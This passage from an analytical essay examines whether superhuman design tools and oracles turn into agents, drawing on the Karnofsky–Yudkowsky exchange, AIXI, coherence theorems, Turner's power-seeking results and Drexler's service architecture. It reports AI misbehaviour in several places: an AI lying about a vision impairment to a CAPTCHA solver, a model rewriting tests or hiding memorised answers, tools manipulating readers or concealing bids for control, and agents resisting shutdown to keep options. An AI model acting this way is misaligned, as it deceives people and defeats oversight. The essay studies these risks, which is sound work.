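Other targets fail in different ways. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is near and certain, and the patient gives up and dies. The disease is gone at no cost, and the forecast was correct. Scoring reports by how good the outcome is would reward exaggeration, as it did with the maintenance plans. The reporting step, which Karnofsky had thought harmless, therefore brings back the oracle's incentive to persuade.

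Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program could print the plan using a fixed procedure that isn't driven by a utility function. Such a procedure prints "80%" no matter who is reading. This seems to solve the problem, because the program no longer searches through possible effects on the reader's mind. But it also can't adapt to a confused reader, so a plan too complex for the standard format stays unreadable.

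### Why route-finding is an easy case

Yudkowsky also thought that Google Maps was a poor guide to more capable systems. Even a route planner cannot check every route. A standard method called A* gives each partial route a number

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come, and it always extends the partial route with the lowest *f*. If *h* is never too high, A* finds the best route. A faster variant multiplies *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1, and then guarantees only that the route costs at most *w* times the minimum. If *w* is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the driver may get any route of up to 60 minutes. Which one it is depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on what the driver asked for.

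Rubik's Cube is harder because nobody has a quick formula for how far a scrambled cube is from being solved, although a program can check any proposed solution exactly. By Yudkowsky's account, mathematicians and programmers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new software. A tool that could beat humanity at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be very different from a fixed procedure that scores a list.

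Approximate answers are not dangerous in themselves. A driver who gets a 50-minute route when a 40-minute one exists loses ten minutes. The range of options matters more, as it does with programs that search chess moves or impeller shapes. A route planner can return only drives along existing roads, whereas a plan for securing a town's water could include cutting off the next town's supply.

### The exchange about AIXI

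To make the argument more precise, Karnofsky restated his proposal in the comments in terms of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. No real computer can run AIXI, but its equations are much less vague than ordinary English. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. If two programs fit the observations equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

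Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI. A program could then compute AIXI's best policy (its rule for what to do in every situation), print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects using AIXI's own probabilities. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the policy, adjust the quantity it was meant to maximise if anything looked destructive, and run the program again. Once satisfied, they would carry out the policy by other means. He expected to learn more from experiments like this than from safety theory developed before a working system existed.

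Yudkowsky replied that the proposal fails before the program prints anything. AIXI's reward is part of the data it receives, so engineers can have it maximise any function of that data, but not a state of the outside world. At the waterworks, AIXI could maximise the reading on the reservoir gauge, but jamming the gauge would achieve this as well as filling the reservoir. The engineers can't fix this by specifying water as the goal, because AIXI models the world with a vast mixture of programs, and nobody knows which part of those programs represents water, if any does. Yudkowsky described the problem as unsolved even for a goal as modest as making gliders (small travelling patterns) in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

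Printing AIXI's policy would be no easier, because its plans are raw output signals with no step labelled "order a pump". A translator would need to know both what the signals do and what people can understand.

Karnofsky answered that he was not recommending AIXI, and that ordinary software had overcome both difficulties many times. Google Maps, for example, works from limited data and doesn't think as people do, but its display lets a driver see what will happen. Yudkowsky distrusted arguments from analogy because everyone can pick their own favourite analogy. He offered his own example, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought that finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder than with Google Maps. The exchange ended with Karnofsky guessing that the entry's makers did have ways of finding out,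 and asking for real examples in which the tool approach had failed.

Yudkowsky seems right about AIXI, but he also said that other systems need not share its faults. A tool for designing pumps can avoid the gauge problem if engineers write the simulator themselves. They define "flow rate" in the simulator, so there is no gauge to jam, although a design might still exploit an error in the simulator. A tool that learns its model of the world from data is closer to AIXI, because its makers have to discover what the numbers inside it represent.

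### The plan that puts the AI in charge

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool could lead to an agent even if its report has no flaws. The best plan for reaching a goal would use the owner's resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

Suppose the waterworks asks for the plan most likely to keep the reservoir full all year, and the tool compares three.

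| Plan | Probability that the reservoir stays full |
|---|---|
| Staff follow a printed schedule | 0.93 |
| Staff consult the tool every morning and do as it suggests | 0.96 |
| The tool controls the pumps directly | 0.99 |

Karnofsky's calculation selects direct control, and the report recommends it. The program has worked as designed. The morning consultations also resemble a case Armstrong describes, in which people rely on the tool's advice so regularly that it indirectly becomes an agent. He adds that the plan might be so complicated that the tool becomes an agent as a side effect.

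A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered, correctly, that "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. He added that he could build a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far the toy case applies to the world.

The argument carries over only if the plans being compared include the AI itself. A search over impeller designs doesn't include the option of letting the AI run the pumps. The argument is stronger when the design contains software. A tool that designs pump controllers searches among programs, and the highest-scoring one may well be a program that models the waterworks and plans ahead, in which case the tool would have designed an agent without being one.

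The waterworks can still refuse a plan that openly asks for control of the pumps. Armstrong suggests that the tool might hide that request, depending on the preferences its makers gave it. But the tool would have a reason to hide it only if it chose its reports for their effects, and a program that prints its results by a fixed procedure does not. His argument is a better reason to check proposals for hidden transfers of control than to expect the tool to lie.

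### Danger in the plan itself

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They discussed a system that plans far better than people but only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what difference the human readers would make. If a superintelligence designed a nanomachine, a laboratory would make the same molecule whether the superintelligence sent it the DNA sequence directly or a person retyped the sequence into an email.

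Ngo then proposed a narrower system that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and works out what would achieve the goal there. It reasons about consequences but doesn't choose its own outputs to bring any about. Yudkowsky granted that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", if anyone could build it. But a user could describe the real world to it, and one more line of code could carry out the plan it returned. He replied that the danger had always come from "the structure of planning", not from the system's caring about reality. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* later discussed Ngo's difficulty with this idea. The post likewise records the view that the problem comes from how hard the search is, so it also affects an oracle that only outputs plans.

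In the small example of the disinfectant that dissolves lead, the tool had no aims, its report contained no false statement, and the staff willingly followed its recommendation, but lead still got into the water. Harm like this is more likely with harder problems. People have usually tried the familiar solutions already, so a search that succeeds where they failed tends to find a solution outside their experience.

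Still, a plan that harms people by accident differs from one that works by deceiving or overpowering them. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the engineering and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designed nanosystems and spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators would be lethal. Ngo then suggested measuring how much reward the system gains by starting to model people, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If the gain is small, training does little to push the system towards manipulation.

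Yudkowsky didn't think reward would settle the question, because a system can gain abilities that nobody selected for. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations, which evolution had never rewarded. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones too. The history of AI gives Ngo some support, however. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has met several of its grand challenges, such as chess, with systems much less general than people had expected to need.

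Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a superhuman theorem-prover need not be an agent. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" to the question of whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at manipulating people. He therefore gave up the claim that a superintelligent design tool must in principle be an agent, and his case depends on what training tends to produce.

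Karnofsky's separation is still useful for a design tool. A program with no code for ordering parts or sending messages can't do either, and its users get a chance to refuse. The value of that chance depends on how well they can judge the design. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress in stating exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestion. Part of the answer must be that approval adds whatever the approver can find out independently. An engineer can measure a bronze impeller in an afternoon. But if the design is a new molecule or a million lines of control software, and the tool's own report is the only evidence that it is safe, approving it is not much different from letting the tool act.

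### The 2025 answer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the question in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say little there about reports and plans. They argue that engineers now grow AI systems by training them and cannot make them docile just by wanting to. Training that makes the systems more effective also tends to make them more driven. They also say that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because users and investors want them. Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, and *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), which otherwise favours tools, treats this as a coordination problem between developers.

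These arguments support the training claim and the economic claim, but they leave open whether someone who wanted a superhuman design tool could build one that is not an agent. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building general AI, points to systems for games, image recognition and scientific prediction that are already superhuman at their own tasks, and notes that many designs lie between the narrow and the fully general. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions whether strange motives must lead to disaster. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. The response also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power. If a design tool never had the opportunity to seize power, its safety would depend less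 on its motives.

The evidence on the website comes largely from systems that already had some freedom to act while working through tasks. In one test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and told the person that it had a vision impairment. In an example closer to design, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated at programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the values the tests expected, or by changing the tests.

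Cheating of this kind doesn't require an agent. A simple program that generates thousands of candidates and keeps whichever passes the most tests would also keep a list of memorised answers if it generated one. But some users also reported that Claude began hiding the memorised answers in other files, which is harder to explain without an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the model had some knowledge that its users wanted something else. Unless somebody read the code, either kind of cheating would leave the waterworks with control software that passed every test in the specification and failed on the first day that the tests did not cover.

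## A program that ranks bridge designs: does consistent choice imply far-reaching goals?

Yudkowsky's later case against design tools depends on what training tends to produce. An older argument, which doesn't depend on facts about training, uses a theorem about consistent choice to conclude that any sufficiently capable system maximises a utility function, whatever its makers intended. If this argument is sound, a superhuman design tool must be an agent.

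A small design tool is enough to test the argument. A town wants a footbridge and has three designs: a steel arch, a timber truss and a concrete beam. A program reads the drawings, simulates floods and crowds on each bridge, prints the designs from best to worst, and stops. It ranks the arch first, the truss second and the beam last.

### Four axioms and a theorem

This ranking doesn't show how much better the arch is than the truss. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure such gaps with gambles. Suppose the planning office will certainly approve the truss but may refuse the arch, and a refusal leaves the town with the beam. Applying for the arch is then a gamble between the best design and the worst.

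Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are four conditions on a chooser's preferences among gambles L, M and N, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. Here, "the program prefers L to M" means only that it ranks L higher, and "the program is indifferent" means that it ranks them equally.

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
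2. Transitivity: a chooser that ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, ranks L at least as high as N.
3. Continuity: if the chooser prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
4. Independence: if the chooser prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability *p*, otherwise N" to "M with probability *p*, otherwise N", for every N and every *p* above zero.

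By the theorem, if a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

For the footbridge, set the utility of the arch at 1 and that of the beam at 0. Suppose the program ranks the truss above the gamble when the arch has a 50% chance of approval, below it when the chance is 70%, and level with it at 60%. Then

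*u*(truss) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

If the program had been indifferent only at a 90% chance of the arch, the truss would have scored 0.9, almost as high as the arch. We can also use the truss's actual score of 0.6 to work out how the program must rank options it has not yet compared. A gamble with a 50% chance of the arch, 20% of the truss and 30% of the beam has an expected utility of 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.62, so a program that satisfies the axioms must rank it just above the certain truss.

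The outcomes in the theorem can be of any kind. Here they are three bridges, but they could also be states of the whole world a century from now.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone can know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities when nobody has seen one. He begins with circular preferences. Suppose the program ranked the arch above the truss, the truss above the beam, and the beam above the arch, and the town let it pay £100 whenever it could swap a design for a higher-ranked one. A builder could sell it the truss in place of the beam, then the arch in place of the truss, then the beam in place of the arch. In this scheme, which philosophers call a money pump, the town would pay £300 and end up with the beam it started with.

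According to the argument, training, competition or a system's own corrections tend to remove such obvious losses, and nobody could expect to find any that remain in a system much more capable than people. So its choices will satisfy the axioms, as far as anyone can tell, and by the theorem it maximises expected utility. A very capable utility maximiser is dangerous, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with most goals.

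The last step of the argument is weak. The theorem provides a utility function over the options the system chooses between, in this case bridge designs, but the danger comes from utility functions over the future of the world.

### How little the theorem excludes

Drexler points out that a system observably violates the axioms only if its choices fit no possible utility function. A system satisfies them if it never acts, if it is indifferent between all outcomes, or if it acts only once, because then there is no second choice to conflict with the first. The footbridge program prints one ranking and ends, so it could predict floods with superhuman accuracy and still satisfy the axioms in this trivial way.

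He adds that a group of consistent systems need not behave like one consistent system. For example, the town might use three programs, each with its own criterion, and combine their rankings by vote.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Arch | Truss | Beam |
| Ease of repair | Truss | Beam | Arch |
| Cost | Beam | Arch | Truss |

The panel of three programs ranks the arch above the truss, the truss above the beam, and the beam above the arch, each by two votes to one. Each program's own ranking is transitive, but the panel's is circular, so no utility function describes the panel's choices. The disagreement may be useful to the town, which can consult the cost program without the other two.

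The AI researcher Rohin Shah has a more general objection, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs before replying to it. Take any behaviour at all. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system does *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The system maximises this function perfectly, even if all it does is twitch on the floor. The town that paid £300 for its own beam also counts as rational if it wanted exactly that series of contracts. Grace compares the town to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, because the traveller wanted a few days in Paris.

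So any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. To predict what the system will do, we must also assume that its utility depends on a particular feature of the world, such as how many people cross the river next year. Training might make that true, or customers might ask for such a system, but the axioms do not imply it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. The theorem derives a utility function from the axioms, but it does not show that a chooser who breaks an axiom will lose anything. Each axiom needs a separate argument that breaking it causes a loss, and the argument for completeness is weak. Suppose a version of the program ranks one design above another only if it is no worse on either cost or lifetime and better on at least one. A truss costs £100,000 and lasts 40 years, while a beam costs £140,000 and lasts 60, so neither ranks above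 the other. The program is not indifferent between them either. If it were, raising the truss's price to £105,000 would put it below the beam, but the two remain unranked.

A builder might try to exploit this by swapping the cheap truss for the beam and then the beam for the expensive truss, which would cost the town £5,000 for nothing. The program can avoid this loss by never accepting a design that ranks below one it has already given up, even though its preferences are still incomplete and fit no single utility function.

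Incomplete rankings are also useful in a design tool. For example, the set of options in Drexler's proposal for oracles is an incomplete ranking, so the town still decides how many pounds an extra year of use is worth.

### A pressure towards consistency

Grace agrees that consistency does not logically imply goals, but argues that it can make them more likely. A behaviour may be possible for a consistent system and still be rare among the systems people build. Behaviour that looks consistent from outside may also come from conflicting internal preferences.

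Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for what may be less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could defend these choices by inventing a strange preference that they satisfy. But if the assistant has ordinary preferences for gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each deal, it is wasting money. The assistant might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

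Grace expects the corrected system to resemble the old one but with less internal conflict. A buyer who valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. The corrected system will pursue its aims more forcefully because it no longer undoes its own work. Grace compares the uncorrected system to a company that rotates between three chief executives, each reversing the others' policies.

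She does not know how strong this pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and the argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. If it does apply to design tools, the result looks fairly harmless. Engineers who noticed the circular vote would replace it with a weighted score, and the panel would judge bridges better but would not start ranking states of the town. The same pressure would make an agent that already spends the town's money more effective at getting whatever it was trying to get.

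### Why most random rewards favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) assume that agents maximise reward and study which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning reward to states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent manages the footbridge project. Letting the council shut it down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others, the arch, the truss or the beam. If the rewards for these four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

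The result does not really depend on chance. If we shift any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 4 and 2, round the four outcomes, shutdown is best only in the arrangement that gives it the 9. Turner and colleagues prove general versions for environments with this kind of symmetry, in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another.

They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, the best future reward the agent can get from there, averaged over reward functions:

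POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total reward obtainable from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single reward averages 1/2, the best of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. Shutdown therefore has a power of 1/2 and staying on has a power of 3/4, so for most reward functions the optimal action also gains power.

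The advantage of staying on depends on foresight. With γ at 0, an agent counts only the reward of the next state. If staying on leads first to a waiting state, from which the agent later picks a bridge, the chance that it prefers staying on falls from three in four to one in two.

The calculation doesn't apply to the original footbridge program. If that program prints only its top choice, it has three possible outputs, none of which is "stay on", and its run ends after any of them. No output leaves more options open than another, so random rewards would favour each a third of the time.

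But suppose the town keeps the program running for a year, lets it revise its recommendation every month, and rewards it for the number of people who cross the river in December. Many outcomes remain possible if the council likes January's recommendation, but only one if the council dislikes it and cancels the contract. For most reward functions over those outcomes, the optimal policy is to keep the contract, even if that requires recommending a worse bridge in January.

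Engineers do not choose rewards at random. Someone who knows the actual reward function should calculate what it favours instead of counting other reward functions. If the actual function rewards only shutdown, the optimal agent shuts down. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which real training rarely finds, though Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

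### Useful power and pursued power

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that these arguments tend to conflate. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving many goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

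Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Recent papers he quotes, by Leonard Dung (2024) and Adam Bales and colleagues (2024), define instrumental convergence as goal realisation alone. The argument for disaster depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, and Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes it.

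The four-outcome example supports him. Staying on is better in three cases out of four, but that count ignores how much better. An agent that scores its favourite bridge at 0.81 and shutdown at 0.80 would let the council switch it off if resisting lowered the bridge's score by even 0.02.

Thorstad is less convincing about misaligned goals. He accepts that developers will sometimes give agents slightly wrong goals, but he argues that an agent that overvalues green tea does not threaten humanity, and he sees little evidence for the extreme errors that a catastrophe would require. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone alive tumours in order to test drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused for sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that language models can interpret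 such an instruction properly, but weaker evidence about what they do under pressure to score well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote software that just returned memorised test answers, even though it could presumably have explained why software should not do this.

A resource can be useful to the footbridge program without the program pursuing it. More computing time would make its ranking more reliable, so goal realisation holds, but the program has no way to get more.

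### Goals that end with the task

Drexler argues that advanced tools can remain without far-reaching goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that even a superintelligent system can have a goal that ends within ten minutes. His example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence in front of it. A more intelligent version would translate better, but it still wouldn't care what happens afterwards. Training for efficiency can also remove detours such as self-preservation, and any planning for them.

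As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, a narrow goal does not by itself limit the resources a system might use to pursue it. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The footbridge program avoids this if its goal is to produce the best ranking it can in ten minutes on one machine, the time limit is real, and nothing after the ten minutes affects the score.

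Drexler accepts that an economy full of AI services would show something like the convergent subgoals. People keep useful programs, pay to protect them from tampering and fund research to improve them. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and thinks treating them as the will of a superintelligence is like attributing a will to the world economy. The footbridge program may survive for decades without doing anything to protect itself, because engineers like its rankings. It is reassuring that the program needs no motive to survive, but the market could still preserve harmful services as long as customers liked them.

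He also claims that nearly all practical tasks are bounded or can be divided into bounded tasks. Translation and ranking are easy cases, but building the bridge would take a year or more, and nobody can list all the problems in advance.

### Long projects as a kind of wanting

Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that a system good at long-horizon tasks will inevitably act as if it wants something. The claim is about the system's behavior, not its feelings. A blender does not want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

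Suppose an AI manages the construction of the footbridge. The river floods the site, the steel supplier goes bankrupt, and the diggers find peat under one bank. If the AI still delivers the bridge, it must have kept returning to the same target after every setback. It wants the bridge, in Soares's sense, and may treat a council's attempt to cancel the project as another setback to overcome. He adds that the target may not be the one its makers intended, just as people invented birth control although evolution had selected them for leaving descendants.

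A critical review under the post suggests three ways to avoid this. The AI might also want to act with integrity, and might put that ahead of the project when the two conflict. It might be persistent, but not to the point of working against people. Or people could choose not to build AI that completes long projects on its own, and stay involved themselves, as with an oracle. A design tool allows the third option.

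Soares's definition also covers some systems that seem quite controllable. A language model will help if asked how to finish the bridge despite the flood, or how to cancel the project cheaply. If it had a telephone and a bank account, it might pursue either aim through many setbacks, but somebody could still change the aim by changing the request. The dangerous case is a system whose aim stays the same when the request changes, and success at long projects is not enough to show that a system is like that.

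Keeping humans involved takes repeated work, because an oracle cannot simply write out the whole plan at the start. If the project has twelve monthly decisions and one of three things could go wrong before each, a complete plan has 3¹² = 531,441 branches, so the council would have to come back every month with the latest news. From outside, the council and the oracle together would look much like Soares's persistent agent. Whether the oracle itself has a goal for the bridge depends on its training. If training scored each month's answer separately, on how sound it looked to engineers at the time, the oracle could not raise its January score by influencing February's question. Influencing that question could raise its score if the score depended on whether the bridge stood at the end of the year.

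Design also takes persistence. A program might try a thin arch, find that it buckles, thicken it, find that it is now too heavy for the riverbank, and go on like this for thousands of rounds. Soares could fairly describe a program that gets around obstacles this way as wanting a light bridge that stands up. But the obstacles are buckling loads and soil strengths in a simulator. Unless training has also produced an inner optimiser, a search process inside the network with its own objective, the program persists only against obstacles the simulator contains, such as weak soil, and has no way to deal with a councillor who votes to cancel the bridge.

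## Drexler's design service, stage by stage

A program that ranks three finished bridge designs does only part of a designer's job. Someone still has to find out what the town wants, draw the candidates and deal with any problems after the bridge opens. In his 2019 report, Drexler outlined a superintelligent design service that would do all of this, and he argued that none of it requires an agent with goals of its own. The service would divide the work as human engineers already do. Drexler thinks the service is no more complicated than a single agent that has learned engineering, because such an agent would have to do the same tasks internally.

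Drexler's outline is abstract, so here is an invented example. A regional health authority wants a ventilator for small rural clinics with little money and unreliable electricity. A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of patients who can't breathe on their own.

### From a conversation to a specification

The authority's staff begin by describing the clinics to a conversational interface, sketching the room where the machine will stand and complaining about a model they bought ten years ago. The interface turns this into an informal concept of a portable ventilator that an ordinary nurse can keep running through a power cut. The interface's developers train it to capture what people mean, and the staff decide whether it has succeeded.

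The next layer turns the concept into a formal specification that a computer can test designs against.

| What the staff ask for | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| It has to survive a power cut | Eight hours on battery at 40 °C |
| It mustn't damage anyone's lungs | Airway pressure never above 40 cm of water |
| It should suit large and small patients | Breaths of 200 to 600 ml, each within 10% of the setting |
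| It has to be cheap | Parts cost less than $2,000 |

This layer also translates in the other direction. If no available battery lasts eight hours at that price, it reports the conflict in ordinary language, and the staff choose between a shorter battery life and a higher price. The layer optimises translation accuracy, and its score does not depend on which option they choose. Drexler regards these decisions as part of the service rather than a delay, because designing the right machine requires finding out what people want.

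*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) describes an earlier version of the architecture, which kept the conversational component out of the engineering. That component would handle the user's language and the vocabulary of the field, while other components proposed and judged designs. The component best equipped to persuade the staff therefore plays no part in choosing which ventilator to recommend, a safety benefit that would be easy to lose in a more integrated system.

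### Generate and test

The core of the service works by generate and test, which means producing many candidates, scoring each and building on the best. One component proposes ventilators. A simulator runs each of them on virtual patients, and an evaluator, the program that scores candidates, compares the results with the specification. The first round might produce these three:

| Candidate | Battery life | Largest error in breath volume | Cost of parts | Result |
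|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine blower | 6 hours | 4% | $1,700 | Fails on battery life |
| Motor that squeezes a rubber bag | 14 hours | 18% | $500 | Fails on breath volume |
| Bag squeezer with a flow sensor | 12 hours | 7% | $650 | Passes |

The next round might try the third design with a smaller motor or a different sensor, and the search can continue for thousands of rounds until its computing budget runs out. The search optimises a drawing's score in a simulated clinic. People decide what the score measures and choose among the best designs at the end, but they don't have to inspect each candidate.

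The specification will leave things out. The staff probably didn't mention that a nurse must be able to disinfect the casing, because it seemed too obvious. Drexler therefore has the evaluator apply general constraints as well as those in the request.

Good new designs go into a shared library in a general form, so that a valve invented for this ventilator might later be used in an anaesthetic machine. The 2015 version includes a curator, a component that admits designs that meet criteria people set for novelty and performance. The library lets the service improve with experience even if the component that proposes designs starts every job from the same state, with no memory of earlier clients.

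### Screening, deployment and feedback

A design that leaves the core must pass screening by other AI systems, which look for hazards and compare it with rival designs. Engineers, the health authority and a medical regulator then decide whether anyone should build it.

Once the clinics have the machine, they report what happens to it. If dust clogs the flow sensor after three months, the next specification can require a filter. Developers also use these reports, with help from other AI systems, to upgrade the design tools. What the upgrades optimise depends on what the developers measure. Counting orders instead of sensor failures, for example, would favour tools that design popular ventilators over tools that design reliable ones.

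### The argument from selection

Each component in this architecture has a narrow job, such as translating a request or scoring a drawing. None has the task of improving its own structure or optimising a utility function over states of the world. This is the simpler half of Drexler's case for safety. The other half concerns unassigned aims that a component might pick up in training.

Drexler argues that selection will remove modelling and planning that don't help with the task. Developers keep the components that perform best for the time and computing power they use, and this extra activity uses both without improving performance. The stronger the optimisation, the less of this activity should survive. He compares the result to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its makers optimised it for something else.

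A simple formula shows how this might work:

selection score = design quality − *w* × computing used

Two components produce ventilators of quality 90. One uses 10 units of computing, and the other uses 12 because it also models the careers of the authority's managers. If *w* is 1, they score 80 and 78, and the developers keep the first. Drexler points out that developers don't have to use the market price of computing. If they set *w* at 5, the scores are 40 and 30, so even a little wasted computing becomes a serious disadvantage.

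Shah added a reason to expect this to work in the discussion under his summary of Drexler's report. AI systems mostly become good at things through practice. A component's first attempts to escape its task would fail and lower its score, so training would discourage them long before the component became good at escaping. A commenter objected that a sufficiently general planner might succeed the first time, as AIXI could play perfect chess from the rules alone. Shah replied that nobody has any idea how to build something like AIXI. That was a fair answer in 2019, but it makes the argument depend on the limits of the technology.

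The time limit on a service matters too. Ngo asked Shah whether a service would seize extra resources if they would help it do its bounded task. Shah said it would, and described the hope that no service could seize large resources and make good use of them before its time runs out. Buying a data centre would do little for a ventilator search that runs for an hour, but it might do more for a service that runs for a year.

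### Broad knowledge without broad goals

Designing a ventilator requires knowledge of lungs, batteries, dust, nurses and village electricity. Drexler again cites machine translation as evidence that such broad knowledge isn't dangerous in itself. By 2019, Google was training translation systems on tens of millions of sentence pairs covering almost any subject. One network with 278 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, handled 12 language pairs nearly as well as separate networks of the same size. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns in different languages, which suggests that the network represented meaning as well as vocabulary. Yet the system was still a function that took in one piece of text and returned another.

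So a system can use broad knowledge for a narrow task. The translation example is less informative about planning, because a network can translate well without planning steps towards an outcome. Designing a ventilator involves searching for means to an end, which is closer to the classic agent-risk pattern.

Drexler had been more cautious in 2015, when he proposed to limit what a design system knows. He began with a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems but nobody understands their inner workings. He wrote the building process as an operator:

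Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI so that it does better on the metric. If the metric is intelligence, the result is a smarter system. Drexler would instead use size as the metric and look for the smallest system that still passes tests of general learning ability. ("MDL" in the report's title stands for minimum description length.) Shrinking the system would tend to discard vocabulary and facts about the world, because they take up space and a good learner can pick them up later. It would also tend to discard plans for acting on the world, since a specific plan has to include facts about its targets. Human infants show that a capable learner can start with little of this information.

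Trainers would then teach copies of this small learner one speciality each and keep a record of everything they taught. The component that proposes ventilator valves would learn fluid mechanics and the properties of plastics but nothing about hospital managers, so it couldn't devise a way to deceive them. Restarting it from the same stored state for each job would stop it from building up information about managers.

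This proposal is attractive because it would work even if nobody could tell what goes on inside the component. But it is hard to apply to a ventilator, because a specification that mentions nurses, power cuts and a temperature of 40 °C already reveals something about the machine's users. Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from such details. By 2019 he accepted that some tasks need broad, integrated knowledge, and he relied more on keeping each component focused on its task. Common practice has since moved even further from the 2015 plan, because developers of language models start by training one model on an enormous range of text.

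Drexler did not think that restricting knowledge would be enough, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with dangerous abilities. He also conceded that ways of reasoning from ends to means form a continuum that "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning". The Future of Humanity Institute, which published the proposal, described the range of safe applications as an open question.

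### When a general planner is the cheapest component

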